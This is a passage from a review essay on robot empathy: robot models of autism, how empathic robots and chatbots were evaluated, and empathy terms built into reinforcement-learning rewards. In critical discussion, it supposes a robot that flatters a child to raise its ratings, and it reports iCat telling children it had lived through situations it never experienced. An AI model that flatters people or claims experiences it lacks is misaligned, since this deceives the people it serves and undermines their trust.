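where x is what the robot senses and y what it predicted. Two of its neurons came to represent which game was under way, and Idei and his co-authors call their activity the robot's "intention". After training, only these two neurons could adapt. If the experimenter moved the ball to the other side, the errors pushed the intention towards the new game.

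The researchers then multiplied the estimated variance by e^K, with K set to −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8, and added a tiny minimum value. In a made-up example with an error of 0.1 and an estimated variance of 0.01, the second term of L is about 0.5 at K = 0. At K = 8 it falls to about 0.0002, so the error has almost no effect on L. At K = −8 it rises to about 370.

With normal precision, the robot followed a switch from right to left. In one trial at K = 8, it played correctly until the experimenter changed the game, then kept its old intention and froze. In one trial at K = −8, its intention fluctuated and then stuck at a wrong value, while the robot repeated a movement it had never learned. It performed properly again when the experimenter moved to a game that suited it. Both freezing and inappropriate repetition occurred whether precision was raised or lowered.

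A more systematic test began each trial with an intention that did not fit the game. Across ten networks and 120 trials per setting, abnormal behaviour was more frequent at all four altered settings than at the normal one. Some robots classed as "outwardly normal" also had a wrong intention but behaved normally by responding to what they sensed from moment to moment.

Van de Cruys and colleagues theorise that rigid behaviour reduces error, but the robot's weighted errors were sometimes even larger after its intention had stuck than before. Idei and his co-authors suggest that their set-up was too simple, because the robot saw only the ball and not its own arms. A robot that could see its arms might reduce its errors by making a movement whose appearance it could predict perfectly, much as some autistic people may do when they flap their hands.

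The experiment shows that altered precision is enough to make this robot rigid. The researchers had no human data to compare the robot with, and left comparisons with clinical cases to future work.

### Altering the learner from the start

Idei's group changed the robot after it had learned, but autism is present while a child is learning. Philippsen and Nagai (2020), in *Deficits in Prediction Ability Trigger Asymmetries in Behavior and Internal Representation*, therefore made the same change to K during training. Their networks had no robot body and learned to draw four ellipses and four figure-eights at four positions on a plane.

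The networks learned to draw the shapes well at every value of K, though they took longer at the extremes. Philippsen and Nagai suggest that a learner with altered precision throughout its life may be able to compensate through experience. But their networks also had an easier task than NAO because it didn't change halfway through, so the difference in timing may not be the only reason they learned well.

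A second parameter, χ, controlled how much a network attended to its input:

input used = χ × actual input + (1 − χ) × own prediction + noise.

At χ = 1 the network used only the input it received, and at 0.1 it used mostly its own predictions. Drawing got worse only when χ was below 0.3. The activity inside the networks separated shapes at different positions best at χ = 0.4, and less well towards both ends of the range. When one shape was left out of training, networks with χ between 0.3 and 0.7 handled it best.

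A network could therefore draw well even if its internal representations were poorly organised. Philippsen and Nagai speculate that there may be two broad types of autism, one at each end of the range. This might explain why some studies report exceptional drawing and others poor handwriting, or why some autistic people are unusually sensitive to sensations and others seem indifferent to them. They say they were not trying to reproduce human data. A network's internal organisation also correlated only weakly with its success with a new shape (0.13 for χ and 0.23 for K, neither statistically significant).

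Idei, Murata and colleagues (2020), in *Homogeneous Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability Induces Overfitting to Sensory Noise*, used NAO and the ball again, but changed the network before learning began. Each neuron has a bias, a constant that makes it easier or harder to activate. The researchers drew the biases of 100 neurons from a distribution with variance k and kept them fixed. At k = 10, which they considered close to the variation among real cortical neurons, the biases typically differed from the average by about 3. At k = 0.1, they differed by about 0.3, so the neurons were nearly alike.

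Robots with similar neurons (k = 0.1 or 1) were worse at returning a real ball, whose speed and timing never exactly matched those in training. They were also worse at noticing that the game had changed, and their movements were jittery. Every network could still reproduce the practised movements when it ran on its own predictions, so a test of familiar routines would have shown no difference in success.

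The explanation was that the networks with similar neurons had overfitted, learning accidental details of the recordings along with the games. Their errors were smaller on the training data but larger on new data, and they underestimated the noise, whose true variance was 0.002. Each game also occupied a very small, sharply defined region of the intention neurons' activity, which may be why the robot kept the same intention.

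This robot links a property of single neurons to clumsiness and inflexibility, with high sensory precision as an intermediate step. But Philippsen and Nagai's results make it doubtful that high precision caused these problems. Their networks did better on an unfamiliar shape when they were forced to underestimate noise during learning, and so treat their input as more precise. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not flatly contradict each other, but underestimating noise may be a symptom of overfitting in NAO's networks rather than the cause of the robot's problems.

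### A comparison with children

A later study of drawing comes closest to a human test. In *Simulating Developmental and Individual Differences of Drawing Behavior in Children*, Philippsen, Tsuji and Nagai (2022) trained ten networks to draw a face, a house, a car, a flower, a human figure and a rocket. They then gave each network the first third of a drawing to complete, and made its sensory information or its predictions a thousand times more or less precise.

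When both sensory information and predictions were imprecise, the network scribbled. With precise sensory information but imprecise predictions, it traced the lines it was given and then scribbled. With imprecise sensory information but precise predictions, it usually finished a recognisable picture, though sometimes the wrong one, such as a face instead of a flower.

For comparison, the researchers used 621 drawings that 104 children aged 2 to 8 had made on incomplete pictures at a science museum. Older children scribbled less and completed more of the pictures, while tracing and colouring in appeared at all ages. Philippsen and colleagues propose that both kinds of precision increase as children grow, and that in children who trace or draw something unrelated, one may have increased faster than the other.

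Comparing the networks' drawings with children's improves on models with no human data, but the comparison relies on resemblance. The researchers told the children to draw whatever they liked, so a child who traced a house may have enjoyed tracing. The networks had no option to colour in. The researchers also altered the networks' precision after training, so no single network developed along the proposed path. The study does not compare autistic with non-autistic children.

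### One behaviour, several causes

The NAO robot became rigid when its network gave errors too little or too much weight, and when its neurons were too alike. Lanillos, Oliva and colleagues (2019), in *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, describe a robot that Yuichi Yamashita and Jun Tani built as a model of schizophrenia. When Yamashita and Tani added noise to the connections between levels of its network, that robot also began to repeat itself.

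Psychiatrists use the term equifinality when different biological causes lead to the same outcome. It limits what researchers can infer when a robot reproduces a symptom. If two different changes to a robot each make it freeze in 60 percent of trials, seeing it freeze gives no evidence about which of the two was made.

To tell the causes apart, researchers need a measurement that differs between them. Weighted prediction errors were very small when Idei and colleagues lowered NAO's precision and very large when they raised it, so they suggest recording the brain activity that signals prediction errors and asking people about their experience. *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders* (2021) concludes from the NAO experiments that classifying conditions by outward behaviour may reveal little about their causes.

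Some evidence from humans suggests a subtler difference than the one in the robots. In 2017 Rebecca Lawson and colleagues reported that autistic adults overestimated how changeable their surroundings were, and that their reactions to expected and unexpected events differed less than other people's did. These findings concern how people adjust precision to circumstances, whereas the 2018 robot had its precision permanently raised or lowered.

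Lanillos and colleagues criticise the field for concentrating on single, simplified effects, often ones that happened to suit the network in use. They found that models of autism dealt mainly with perception, especially excessive attention to detail. For artificial empathy, this focus on perception leaves the largest gap. The NAO robot perceived its partner only as a moving yellow ball. It had no emotion to share and nobody's viewpoint to take. Idei and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their 2020 model can explain social difficulties.

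Researchers could test Smith's hypothesis by modifying Watanabe's robot, which learned to catch a caregiver's emotions from her face. They could raise the robot's sensory precision before it began interacting with her, add a perspective-taking task, and measure emotional contagion and perspective-taking separately. If the robot still caught her distress but could not work out its cause, one early change would have produced the imbalance Smith described. If both abilities declined equally, precision would be a poor explanation for that imbalance.

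### Who misunderstands whom?

All these models place the difference inside one learner. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that it is a mistake to explain problems of social understanding this way. He described a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. Non-autistic people's misreadings of autistic people rarely lead to a diagnosis.

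To address the non-autistic side, Nagai and her colleagues built a headset that alters the wearer's view in real time, for example by increasing the contrast, blurring the scene or adding specks like static on an old television. They based the effects on reports from autistic adults about what they saw and in which conditions, such as bright light, movement or noise. The simulator contains no learner whose development researchers could alter, so it cannot show what causes unusual perception. A few minutes in a headset are also very different from a lifetime of seeing that way.

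The website of Nagai's Cognitive Developmental Robotics Lab describes a project that ran from 2016 to 2022 to help people with developmental disorders understand their own cognitive processes and share them with others. This aim is closer to Milton's concern. The site also lists Nagai as an editor of a 2026 collection of journal articles on neurodiversity, with topics ranging from predictive mechanisms to systems with bodies.

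The evidence for Milton's view is mixed. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. A larger study by Crompton's group in 2025, with 311 people, found no difference between the three kinds of chain. This weakens the claim that mixed pairs communicate worse, but it doesn't support the older view that autistic people cause the problem. Passing on a story is also a different skill from understanding how someone feels.

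Sue Fletcher-Watson and Geoffrey Bird also questioned the premise in a 2020 editorial, *Autism and empathy: What are the real links?* They pointed out that researchers define empathy in different ways, and that an empathic response involves several steps. A person has to notice that someone is feeling something, interpret it, perhaps share it, and then respond. An autistic man may grieve with a friend but not say what she expects to hear, and an observer who judges only by his words could conclude that he feels nothing.

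Bird had also studied alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that is more common among autistic people, though many do not have it. In 2010 he and his colleagues reported that the insula's response to another person's pain varied with alexithymia and not with autism. This suggests adding noise to the pleasure and arousal values that Watanabe's robot receives, which a modeller could easily do. The noise would make it harder for the robot to learn which faces go with which states, and would bear on empathy more directly than any change to NAO's view of a ball.

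A two-sided model would need two learners, each with its own way of expressing what it feels and its own history of reading others. Suppose type A agents show distress by going still 80 percent of the time and by crying 20 percent of the time, while type B agents do the reverse. If each agent recognises only its own type's usual expression, it will recognise distress 80 percent of the time in its own type but only 20 percent of the time in the other. A researcher who tested A only on B's expressions would report that A lacked empathy.

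A model of Milton's double empathy problem would have to include every pairing and score both partners. In the NAO experiments, the human changed the game without warning and only the robot had to adapt. Yoshida and Man's agents all expressed hunger in the same way, so the problem could not arise.

Both partners would also have to keep learning, because misreading could affect development. If a caregiver mistook the stillness of Watanabe's robot for calm, she would respond to its distress with a contented face and teach it to associate the two. An observer might then look for the fault in the robot's network. This would not explain why anyone is autistic, and it should not be taken as support for the discredited theory that cold mothers cause autism. The caregiver here is attentive and means well, but she expects the robot to show distress as she does.

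## How the robots' empathy was tested and what was shown

A badly matched partner can make an agent seem to lack empathy. With robots, it is easier to see empathy that isn't there, because a machine with no concern for anyone can pass most of the tests in this literature.

### What an indifferent machine could score

One common test is whether a robot matches a person's expression. A robot can pass by merely copying the face, so matching is evidence of emotional contagion only if the person's face changes the robot's internal state, which then changes its expression. Researchers can check this by reading the state directly or by looking for its other effects. For example, a robot that has caught fear from a face might also back away from an unfamiliar toy.

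In other tests, the robot has to work out what someone is feeling. Face-reading software can do this, and so can a poker player trying to win his opponent's money, so a high score is evidence of cognitive empathy at most. Sometimes it isn't even that, because if 70 percent of the faces in a test are happy, a program that always answers "happy" is right 70 percent of the time. A test with misleading faces would be harder to pass, such as one where a boy smiles politely at a present he already owns.

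People who rate a robot's empathy can judge only what they see and hear. Park and Whang (2022), in *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction*, separate an empathiser's internal response from what it expresses, partly to allow for a robot that empathises with someone but does not show it. Raters would give that robot a low score, but they could give a high score to a robot that uses suitable phrases without any internal response.

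A few fixed phrases may be enough to make a system seem caring. Cramer (2010), in *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems*, describes a system that sent messages to people who were searching for chemical containers. One version added remarks such as "this can be stressful" to its requests and warnings. When a questionnaire asked what the system cared about most, 33 of 50 participants said keeping them safe. The question assumed that the system cared about something, so the answers may reflect its wording as much as what the participants believed.

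A robot can also change how people behave. Hiolle and Cañamero's needy robot dog drew more care from adults. *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which a more supportive robot tutor raised children's motivation and language test scores. These effects matter to the people concerned, but they don't show that the robots have empathy, because things without empathy can also change behaviour. A recording of a kind teacher, for example, might also have motivated the children.

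Even an indifferent machine can sacrifice itself to help, as a fuse does when it burns out to protect a house. A sacrifice is evidence of empathy only if the loss counts against the agent's own reward. Zhao's agent lost points on its detours to help, but its relief often outweighed the loss. Helping at a loss is more informative if the agent could have escaped the other's distress by giving up less, as in Batson's experiment.

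### The experiments side by side

The table compares the main experiments from earlier sections. The last column gives the highest form of empathy each test could support if the result were entirely convincing.

| System | Robot or simulation | Human partners | What the researchers measured | Control or ablation | Highest form of empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butko and Movellan's contingency detector | Simulation, then RobovieM | One infant for comparison; visitors to an office and a conference | Timing of calls; detection by RobovieM not quantified | Several controllers compared in simulation | None |
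| Butko's doll, Beverly | Robot | 9 | Picking out images with people in them | Different amounts of training | None |
| Sumioka's gaze follower | Simulation | 0 | Order in which skills appeared | Caregiver's behaviour varied | None |
| Spisak's infant with a mobile | Simulation | 0 | Movement of each limb | Several ablations | None |
| Watanabe's mirrored face | Animated face | 1, the experimenter | State and expression in response to a face | None described | Emotional contagion |
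| D'Urso's robot head, Ferdinand | Robot | 18 | Recognition of five expressions; tests on new people not reported | View restricted to the mouth | None, only matching expressions |
| Lim and Okuno's robot | Robot | Several caregivers | Linking new voices to flourishing or distress | Different kinds of baby talk | Emotional contagion |
| Hiolle and Cañamero's AIBO | Robot | Adult caregivers | Care received and liking | Needy and independent versions | None |
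| Ogino's cartoon baby | Animated agent | 1, the experimenter | Reaction to a blank face | Play before and after | Emotional contagion |
| Horii's emotion network | Simulation with recorded data | 1, the experimenter | Separation of emotion categories | Value of touch and sharpening senses removed | None, only sorting emotions |
| Asada's Affetto | Robot | 0 | Response of touch sensors | None described | None |
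| Kawai's M3-Neony | Robot | 1, the experimenter | Links from gestures to commands; success rate not reported | Sharp vision throughout | None, only imitation |
| Seker's blending network | Simulated arm | 0 | Predicted actions | Joint angles removed | None, only imitation |
| Baraglia's helper | Simulation | 0 | Completing failed actions | Different amounts of training | None |
| Feng's rescuer | Simulation | 0 | Shared pain and rescue; success rate not reported | None reported | Emotional empathy, partly built in |
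| Zhao's rescuer | Simulation | 0 | Helping at a cost | Emotion neurons inhibited | Emotional contagion |
| Tong's vat smasher | Simulation | 0 | Rescues | Reward terms removed | Cognitive empathy, with concern built in |
| Yoshida and Man's food sharers | Simulation | 0 | Sharing and survival | Coupling and observation removed | Cognitive empathy, with concern built in |
| Idei's NAO | Robot | 1, the experimenter | Adapting to a changed game | Precision altered | None |

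None of the tests on physical robots in the table could show more than emotional contagion, and every test of helping others at a disadvantage to oneself used a simulation without people. Affetto has the widest gap between theory and test, because Asada's hypothesis extends to morality but the test covers only touch.

The voice test of Lim and Okuno's robot is one of the few that checked whether a learned link worked on unfamiliar material. After caregivers had trained the robot with baby talk, it associated new happy voices with flourishing 90 percent of the time and new sad voices with distress 84 percent of the time. Guessing between the two states would give about 50 percent, so the robot had learned something that carried over to adult speech. But a program that measured only speed and loudness might also do well, because comforting and sad speech can sound so alike.

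### Five weeks of chess

People outside the laboratory have mostly met a different sort of robot. Leite's group tested iCat, a Philips desk robot with an expressive cat-like face, at a Portuguese primary school. It had no arms, so it played chess against the children by calling out its moves. It estimated whether each child was feeling good or bad from the child's face and the state of the game. It responded with facial expressions, offered support when the child seemed unhappy, and remembered who had won their earlier games.

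Nine girls and seven boys aged 8 or 9 all played with the same empathic robot once a week for five weeks, for about 20 minutes at a time. In the first and last weeks they rated how engaged they felt, how helpful the robot was and how much they and the robot affected each other. The ratings stayed level, as Leite and colleagues had predicted. In an earlier study, where iCat reacted only to how well it was doing in the game, some of the ratings had fallen over five sessions.

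This is promising, but the earlier study is a weak substitute for a control group. Leite and colleagues also treated overlapping confidence intervals as strong evidence that the first and last ratings were equivalent. With 16 children, such intervals can be wide enough to overlap even if interest has dropped. For example, data compatible with anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.5 can't rule out a fall of half a point, which might be large enough to matter.

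In the last week, the children also rated the robot's support on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers compared these ratings with those 416 American children had given their peers. iCat's averages were higher on all nine questions. The gap was widest for praising the child when they did well (2.94 against 2.21) and narrowest for understanding the child (2.63 against 2.46). For "iCat cares about me", the averages were 2.75 and 2.27.

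These gaps can't be read as effect sizes for empathy. The American children were 13 on average and were rating friends or classmates, while the Portuguese children were rating a novelty at school. Every child gave the maximum rating to two statements, including "I can count on iCat". The scale's reliability, which reflects how closely ratings of its statements rise and fall together, was 0.52, compared with 0.91 for the original. Statements that every child rates identically can't contribute to reliability, so the low figure may partly reflect how generous the children were. Leite and colleagues warn that children tend to want to please adults.

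To help a struggling child, iCat sometimes played a bad move on purpose, which was the closest it came to giving something up to help. The interviews showed that children took these moves for mistakes. One said that the robot had let him capture its queen and he didn't understand why. When the children ranked four kinds of support, they put praise and reassurance first and the kind that included bad moves last, perhaps because they disliked help that made winning less of an achievement.

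Other studies did compare versions of a robot. Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2012) found that empathic behaviour improved children's view of iCat overall, but warned that badly chosen behaviour could have the opposite effect. The largest long-term comparison in the 2014 paper involved about 100 people who made daily use of Laura, an on-screen exercise adviser. After four weeks, people whose version showed empathy and other relationship-building behaviour rated their working relationship with Laura more highly, and were keener to continue, than people whose version lacked this behaviour. The versions differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of empathy.

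### When the wrong emotion seems kinder

If people judge a robot's empathy by how well it understands someone, they should give a lower rating to a robot that misreads the situation. Cramer, Goddijn and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots*. They showed 133 people a video of an actor playing a cooperative game with iCat. The game went either well or badly, and the robot's comments were accurate, neutral or inaccurate, which made six groups of about 22 people each.

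Participants trusted the robot less when its response did not fit the actor's feelings. But when things were going badly, participants rated its empathic ability higher if it responded as if things were going well. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much either result would matter in practice.

The questionnaire suggests an explanation. According to Cramer's thesis, the scale for empathic ability had four items, including whether the robot tried to keep the person from worrying and whether it cared for the person, with a reliability of 0.84. A robot that makes a cheerful remark to someone who is losing has misread his mood, but it can seem to be trying to cheer him up. A separate question covered whether the robot's statements fitted the person's feelings. Combining the two measures into one empathy score could have hidden the most interesting result.

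### A face may be enough

Yalçin and DiPaola (2019) tried to separate the effects of facial expression and language using M-Path, a virtual character that converses with people in real time. According to Lim and Yalçin's summary, facial expressions alone were enough for people to perceive low-level empathy, and adding language did not significantly increase that perception. The summary gives neither the number of participants nor an effect size. Without those, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that language adds nothing, since a small study could miss a moderate effect.

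People who interacted with a robotic chimpanzee head were more satisfied when it mimicked their head and mouth movements. In another experiment, facial mimicry affected how much empathy people attributed to a robot. Mimicry can therefore improve how people see a robot, even if the robot has no internal state that their expressions could change.

How people react to displayed emotion also depends on context. Lim and Yalçin describe a study of MAX, a virtual opponent in a competitive game. Players found it odd when MAX cheered for their wins, but a version with no emotion irritated them most. When MAX made a calming gesture to a frustrated player, the player's negative emotions decreased. This is a stronger result than a rating because the gesture changed how people felt, but a designer had decided when MAX should make it.

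### Why these studies say little about development

Most of these experiments compare one designed behaviour with another. If people prefer an empathic iCat to a neutral one, that shows they prefer its behaviour, and the result would be the same however the robot had acquired that behaviour. One of iCat's stock lines for a struggling child was that it understood because it had been through similar situations, a false claim that the child had no way of checking.

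Researchers have practical reasons for relying on designed robots. A user study needs a machine that can hold a child's interest for 20 minutes and treat every child similarly. Watanabe's robot couldn't hold a conversation, and a robot that learns from each person it meets soon behaves differently with the next participant. Park and Whang selected only 12 studies of people and robots for their review. They judged that the least studied empathy process in the field was probably conditioning, in which a robot learns a response from events that repeatedly occur together, much as Watanabe's robot did.

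A fairer comparison would use two robots with the same face and voice. One would learn what expressions mean from a caregiver, and a programmer would give the other the same associations. The researchers would check that both robots handled familiar expressions equally well, then introduce them to strangers without telling anyone which was which. If people rated the learner higher, or recovered from distress sooner in its company, the researchers could look for the difference in behaviour that caused this. If nobody could tell the robots apart, the tests would have detected no effect of learning from a caregiver.

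### Rating scales and chatbots

Researchers used to adapt questions from scales for friendship or social support, but they now have scales designed for machines. The RoPE scale, which Charrier, Rieger and colleagues presented in 2019, covers how well a robot seems to understand a person's feelings and respond to them. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* for technology in general. Its ten items cover emotional responsiveness in one part and understanding and trust in the other. They tested candidate items with 324 people and validated the final scale with another 396.

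Both scales make studies easier to compare, but they measure how empathic people perceive a robot to be. They don't fill the gap that Park and Whang described in 2022, when they wrote that they knew of no measure of a robot's empathic capability and proposed something like a Turing test for empathy to find a robot's strengths and weaknesses. PETS also includes trust, so a dependable device could score some points for reasons that have little to do with feeling.

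Language models can receive high empathy ratings without any particular developmental history. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people judge written replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of either selected human writers or trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from an AI. In health care, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) pooled 13 comparisons in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*. The chatbots' empathy ratings were 0.87 standard deviations higher than the professionals', or roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

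These chatbots had no infancy, no battery to keep charged and no caregiver to copy their expressions. They learned from human writing, and their developers usually trained them further on people's judgements of their replies. That further training aimed at something close to a high rating from people. If systems with such different origins can all get high ratings, a high rating is almost no evidence of how a system was developed. The comparison is limited because most of these raters were reading text addressed to somebody else, and a robot also has to get its timing, face and voice right.

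Empathy ratings also depend on what people believe about the source. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 participants. They gave people AI-written replies to their own emotional situations and labelled each reply as written by a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. A story about a robot's upbringing might therefore raise the robot's ratings even if the story were false.

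### Is it enough to seem empathic?

The designer may reply that perceived empathy is the right goal for a companion robot. Park and Whang include this goal in their definition, in which the robot recognises a person's state and responds in order "to elicit a positive perception". Lim and Yalçin likewise find a functional definition well suited to practical systems. A lonely man who feels understood may sleep better, whatever is happening inside the machine. We judge human professionals partly this way too. A tired nurse who comforts a patient well has done her job even if she feels nothing at the time.

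This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses such robots as useless because they don't feel, but it is a less convincing reason to aim for high ratings. Children liked iCat's praise better than its advice, and the people in Cramer's study gave credit for cheerfulness that didn't fit the situation. A robot trained to raise such scores might learn to flatter a child who needs to hear that her queen is in danger. Its designer would do better to measure whether the robot achieves its purpose, such as whether the child plays better chess or the man is less lonely six months later.

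Sherry Turkle, whom Lim and Yalçin cite, strongly opposes machines that put on an emotional façade. Leite and colleagues ask whether researchers should tell children in advance that the robot's concern isn't real, and what happens to a child who relies on the robot if it breaks down. A designer could partly address the concern about honesty by removing lines about experiences the robot never had. In Ovsyannikova's experiments, the AI's replies kept their advantage after people were told an AI had written them, so an honest companion need not lose all its appeal, although Rubin's results suggest it would lose some.

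The goal of seeming empathetic gives a robot no reason to help someone who will never notice. If an old man falls asleep with a pan on the stove, switching off the stove won't make the robot seem more caring unless he finds out. To make the robot do it anyway, a designer has to give it a goal that depends on the man's safety rather than his opinion of the robot.

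## Empathy written into the reward

The most direct way to give a robot a goal that depends on someone's safety is a fixed empathy reward, in which the designer adds a term for others' welfare to whatever the robot already tries to maximise:

R(total) = R(own) + w × Ŵ(other).

R(own) is the reward for the robot's own task, such as a point for each room it cleans. Ŵ(other) is an estimate of how well another person or agent is doing, and the weight w sets how much that estimate counts. If helping lowers the robot's own reward by 2 points and raises the other's estimated welfare by 5, it increases the total reward when w is above 0.4. The robot still has to learn how to act, but learning doesn't change the welfare term. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents had a combined drive of this form, with a weight of 0.5.

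Some researchers instead split the reward into shares, β for the agent and 1 − β for the other. This gives the same trade-off as a weight of w = (1 − β)/β, so a β of 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 1 and a β of 0.25 to a weight of 3.

### Where the estimate can come from

In a simulation, the program can read the other agent's reward directly. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that this rarely works outside simulations, because nobody can see how rewarding an experience is for someone else.

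A robot can also infer what others want from what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used it to train an agent on a mixture of its own reward and the reward it inferred for another agent. But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A man who walks from the kitchen to the garden may like the garden or may want to get away from the kitchen. Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, later tried the 2022 method in a game where a door blocked the other agent's way to something it wanted. The learner wrongly inferred that opening the door was bad for that agent, and opened it less often than it should have.

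The remaining option is for the robot to work out what its own reward would be in the other's place. This requires no access to the other's reward, and the robot can judge a situation without first watching how the other behaves. But it has to assume that the same things are good and bad for both of them.

### Empathic Deep Q-Learning

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) bases its algorithm on this idea and on the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. The algorithm is meant to prevent harms that a designer did not think of. For example, a designer who rewards a robot for cleaning a room may forget to specify that it should not vacuum the cat.

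In Q-learning, an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. In the deep version, a neural network makes the estimate. Empathic Deep Q-Learning uses two networks. The first considers only the robot. After each action, it moves its estimate towards

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ it could take next. The program then constructs an imaginary situation s*, in which the robot and the other agent have swapped places, and uses the same network to judge how good it would be for the robot to be there. The second network learns to predict

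y(emp) = β y + (1 − β) γ max Q(s*, a′),

and the robot chooses the action that this network rates highest. Bussmann and his co-authors call β selfishness. At β = 1 the robot is an ordinary Q-learner.

Suppose a robot can either knock over a cat in its path or steer around it. Knocking the cat over is worth 100 to the robot, which is safer without the cat, and 0 to the cat. Steering around it is worth 80 to each of them. If we ignore the discount, knocking the cat over scores 100β and steering scores 80, so the robot spares the cat if β is below 0.8.

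In the first experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned a point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which removed the only danger and made survival easier. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

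In the second experiment, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on, so once the robot had more batteries than the human, the next one was worth more to the human. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both totals. If the robot takes six batteries and the human three, their totals are 4.5 and 2.7, and equality is 0.75. Equality was highest at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the robot took most of the batteries, and at β = 0.25 it took fewer than the human.

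These results are reported as curves averaged over five runs. A robot explicitly penalized 100 points for harming the cat also learned not to harm it, so the experiment does not show that empathy works better than a rule when the designer has foreseen the harm. The empathic robot's advantage is that it needed no such penalty, because it had learned from its own collisions what harm was.

The algorithm also gives the robot no credit for a step towards a trapped person. Both halves of y(emp) evaluate the future using the first network, which takes only the robot into account. The person is still trapped after the step, and the evaluation doesn't include the robot going on to free her. This may explain why, in Tong and colleagues' water-vat tests, the algorithm rescued people whose vat was close to the shortest route but did badly when a rescue required a detour.

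Tong and his co-authors put their empathy term in the reward, so Q-learning passes the value of a future rescue back to the steps that lead to it. Their agent almost always made the detour.

Bussmann and his co-authors acknowledge how much they built in. The program located the cat and constructed the swapped situation even when the cat was outside the robot's view. It considered only one other agent at a time and had no way to learn which rewards apply to whom. A fall may hurt almost anyone with a body, but people can disagree about whether a food is delicious, and a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall while a cat would not. The researchers suggest combining the method with inverse reinforcement learning, or letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss.

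### Sharing apples in 2026

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose tested the same idea on groups. Each of their agents learns a model f of its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to what happened to another agent j,

r̂ⱼ = f(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′),

to estimate what it would have earned in j's place.

In a game called Clean Up, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when the river fills with waste, and cleaning the river earns nothing. The researchers compared agents that could read the others' true rewards with agents that had to estimate them. They also compared benevolent agents, which gain reward when the others' average outcome rises, with inequality-averse agents, which lose reward when they are ahead of or behind the others. The table gives averages over eight runs.

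| Agents | Group's total points | Points of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,512 | 0 |
| Inequality-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequality-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

Benevolent agents did almost as well with the estimates as with the true rewards, but one agent in each group ended up with nothing. With true rewards, the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning while the richest ate a third of the apples. A term that adds up or averages welfare can be large even when someone is starving, so the designer also has to decide how to combine the welfare of different people.

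The agents in the last row also had a look-ahead, which credited others with what they could expect to earn next, so that an agent cleaning the river didn't seem badly off just before the apples grew. Without it, the group's total was only about half as high, so the last row doesn't show that guessing is better than knowing. When each agent could see only the area around it, inequality-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing.

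Mohamed and colleagues then made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents. The estimates were now wrong, but groups that used them still shared more evenly than groups that used the true rewards. This is a mild test of mistaken projection, because every agent still liked apples. Even agents that could see the true values didn't give more apples to those who valued them more, so estimating the values wrongly was little disadvantage. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can't use a model of its own reward to estimate the rewards of agents that are rewarded for different events.

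### A robot that does not mind the cold

Suppose a robot scores its own situation at 10 times its battery charge, which runs from 0 to 1, and temperature doesn't affect the score. A woman has fallen asleep beside an open window on a freezing night. If the robot leaves the window open, her welfare will fall from 9 to 1. Closing it would use 2 percent of the robot's charge and lower its score by 0.2 points.

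The robot estimates her welfare by imagining itself in her chair. Its charge there would be the same with the window open or closed, so it estimates her loss as 0. Any weight multiplied by 0 is still 0, so the robot leaves the window open and saves its 0.2 points. With the correct loss of 8, any weight above 0.025 would have led it to close the window.

A larger weight could even make things worse. If the program recorded the woman's lack of a battery as an empty battery, the robot would try to take her to its charger, and increasing the weight would make it try harder.

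A robot that had learned empathy by projecting its own states would make the same mistake. Yoshida and Man's 2025 agents learned to read a partner's expression through their own, but this method depended on the two having similar bodies. Suppose a robot grew up with an attentive caregiver, but only a low battery ever distressed it. Cold has never put it in a bad state, so it has no such state to project onto the sleeping woman. If she were awake and grimacing, it might recognise that something was wrong, but the only remedy it had learned would be more energy.

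Tong and his co-authors tried to avoid assuming that others share the agent's goals. Their agent generates many random reward functions and estimates how an action would change what the other could achieve under each one. This works for the vat, since someone trapped inside can't reach anything. But the agent still learns from its own experience what a situation allows it to do, so if cold has never slowed it down, it will not predict that cold could harm anyone else.

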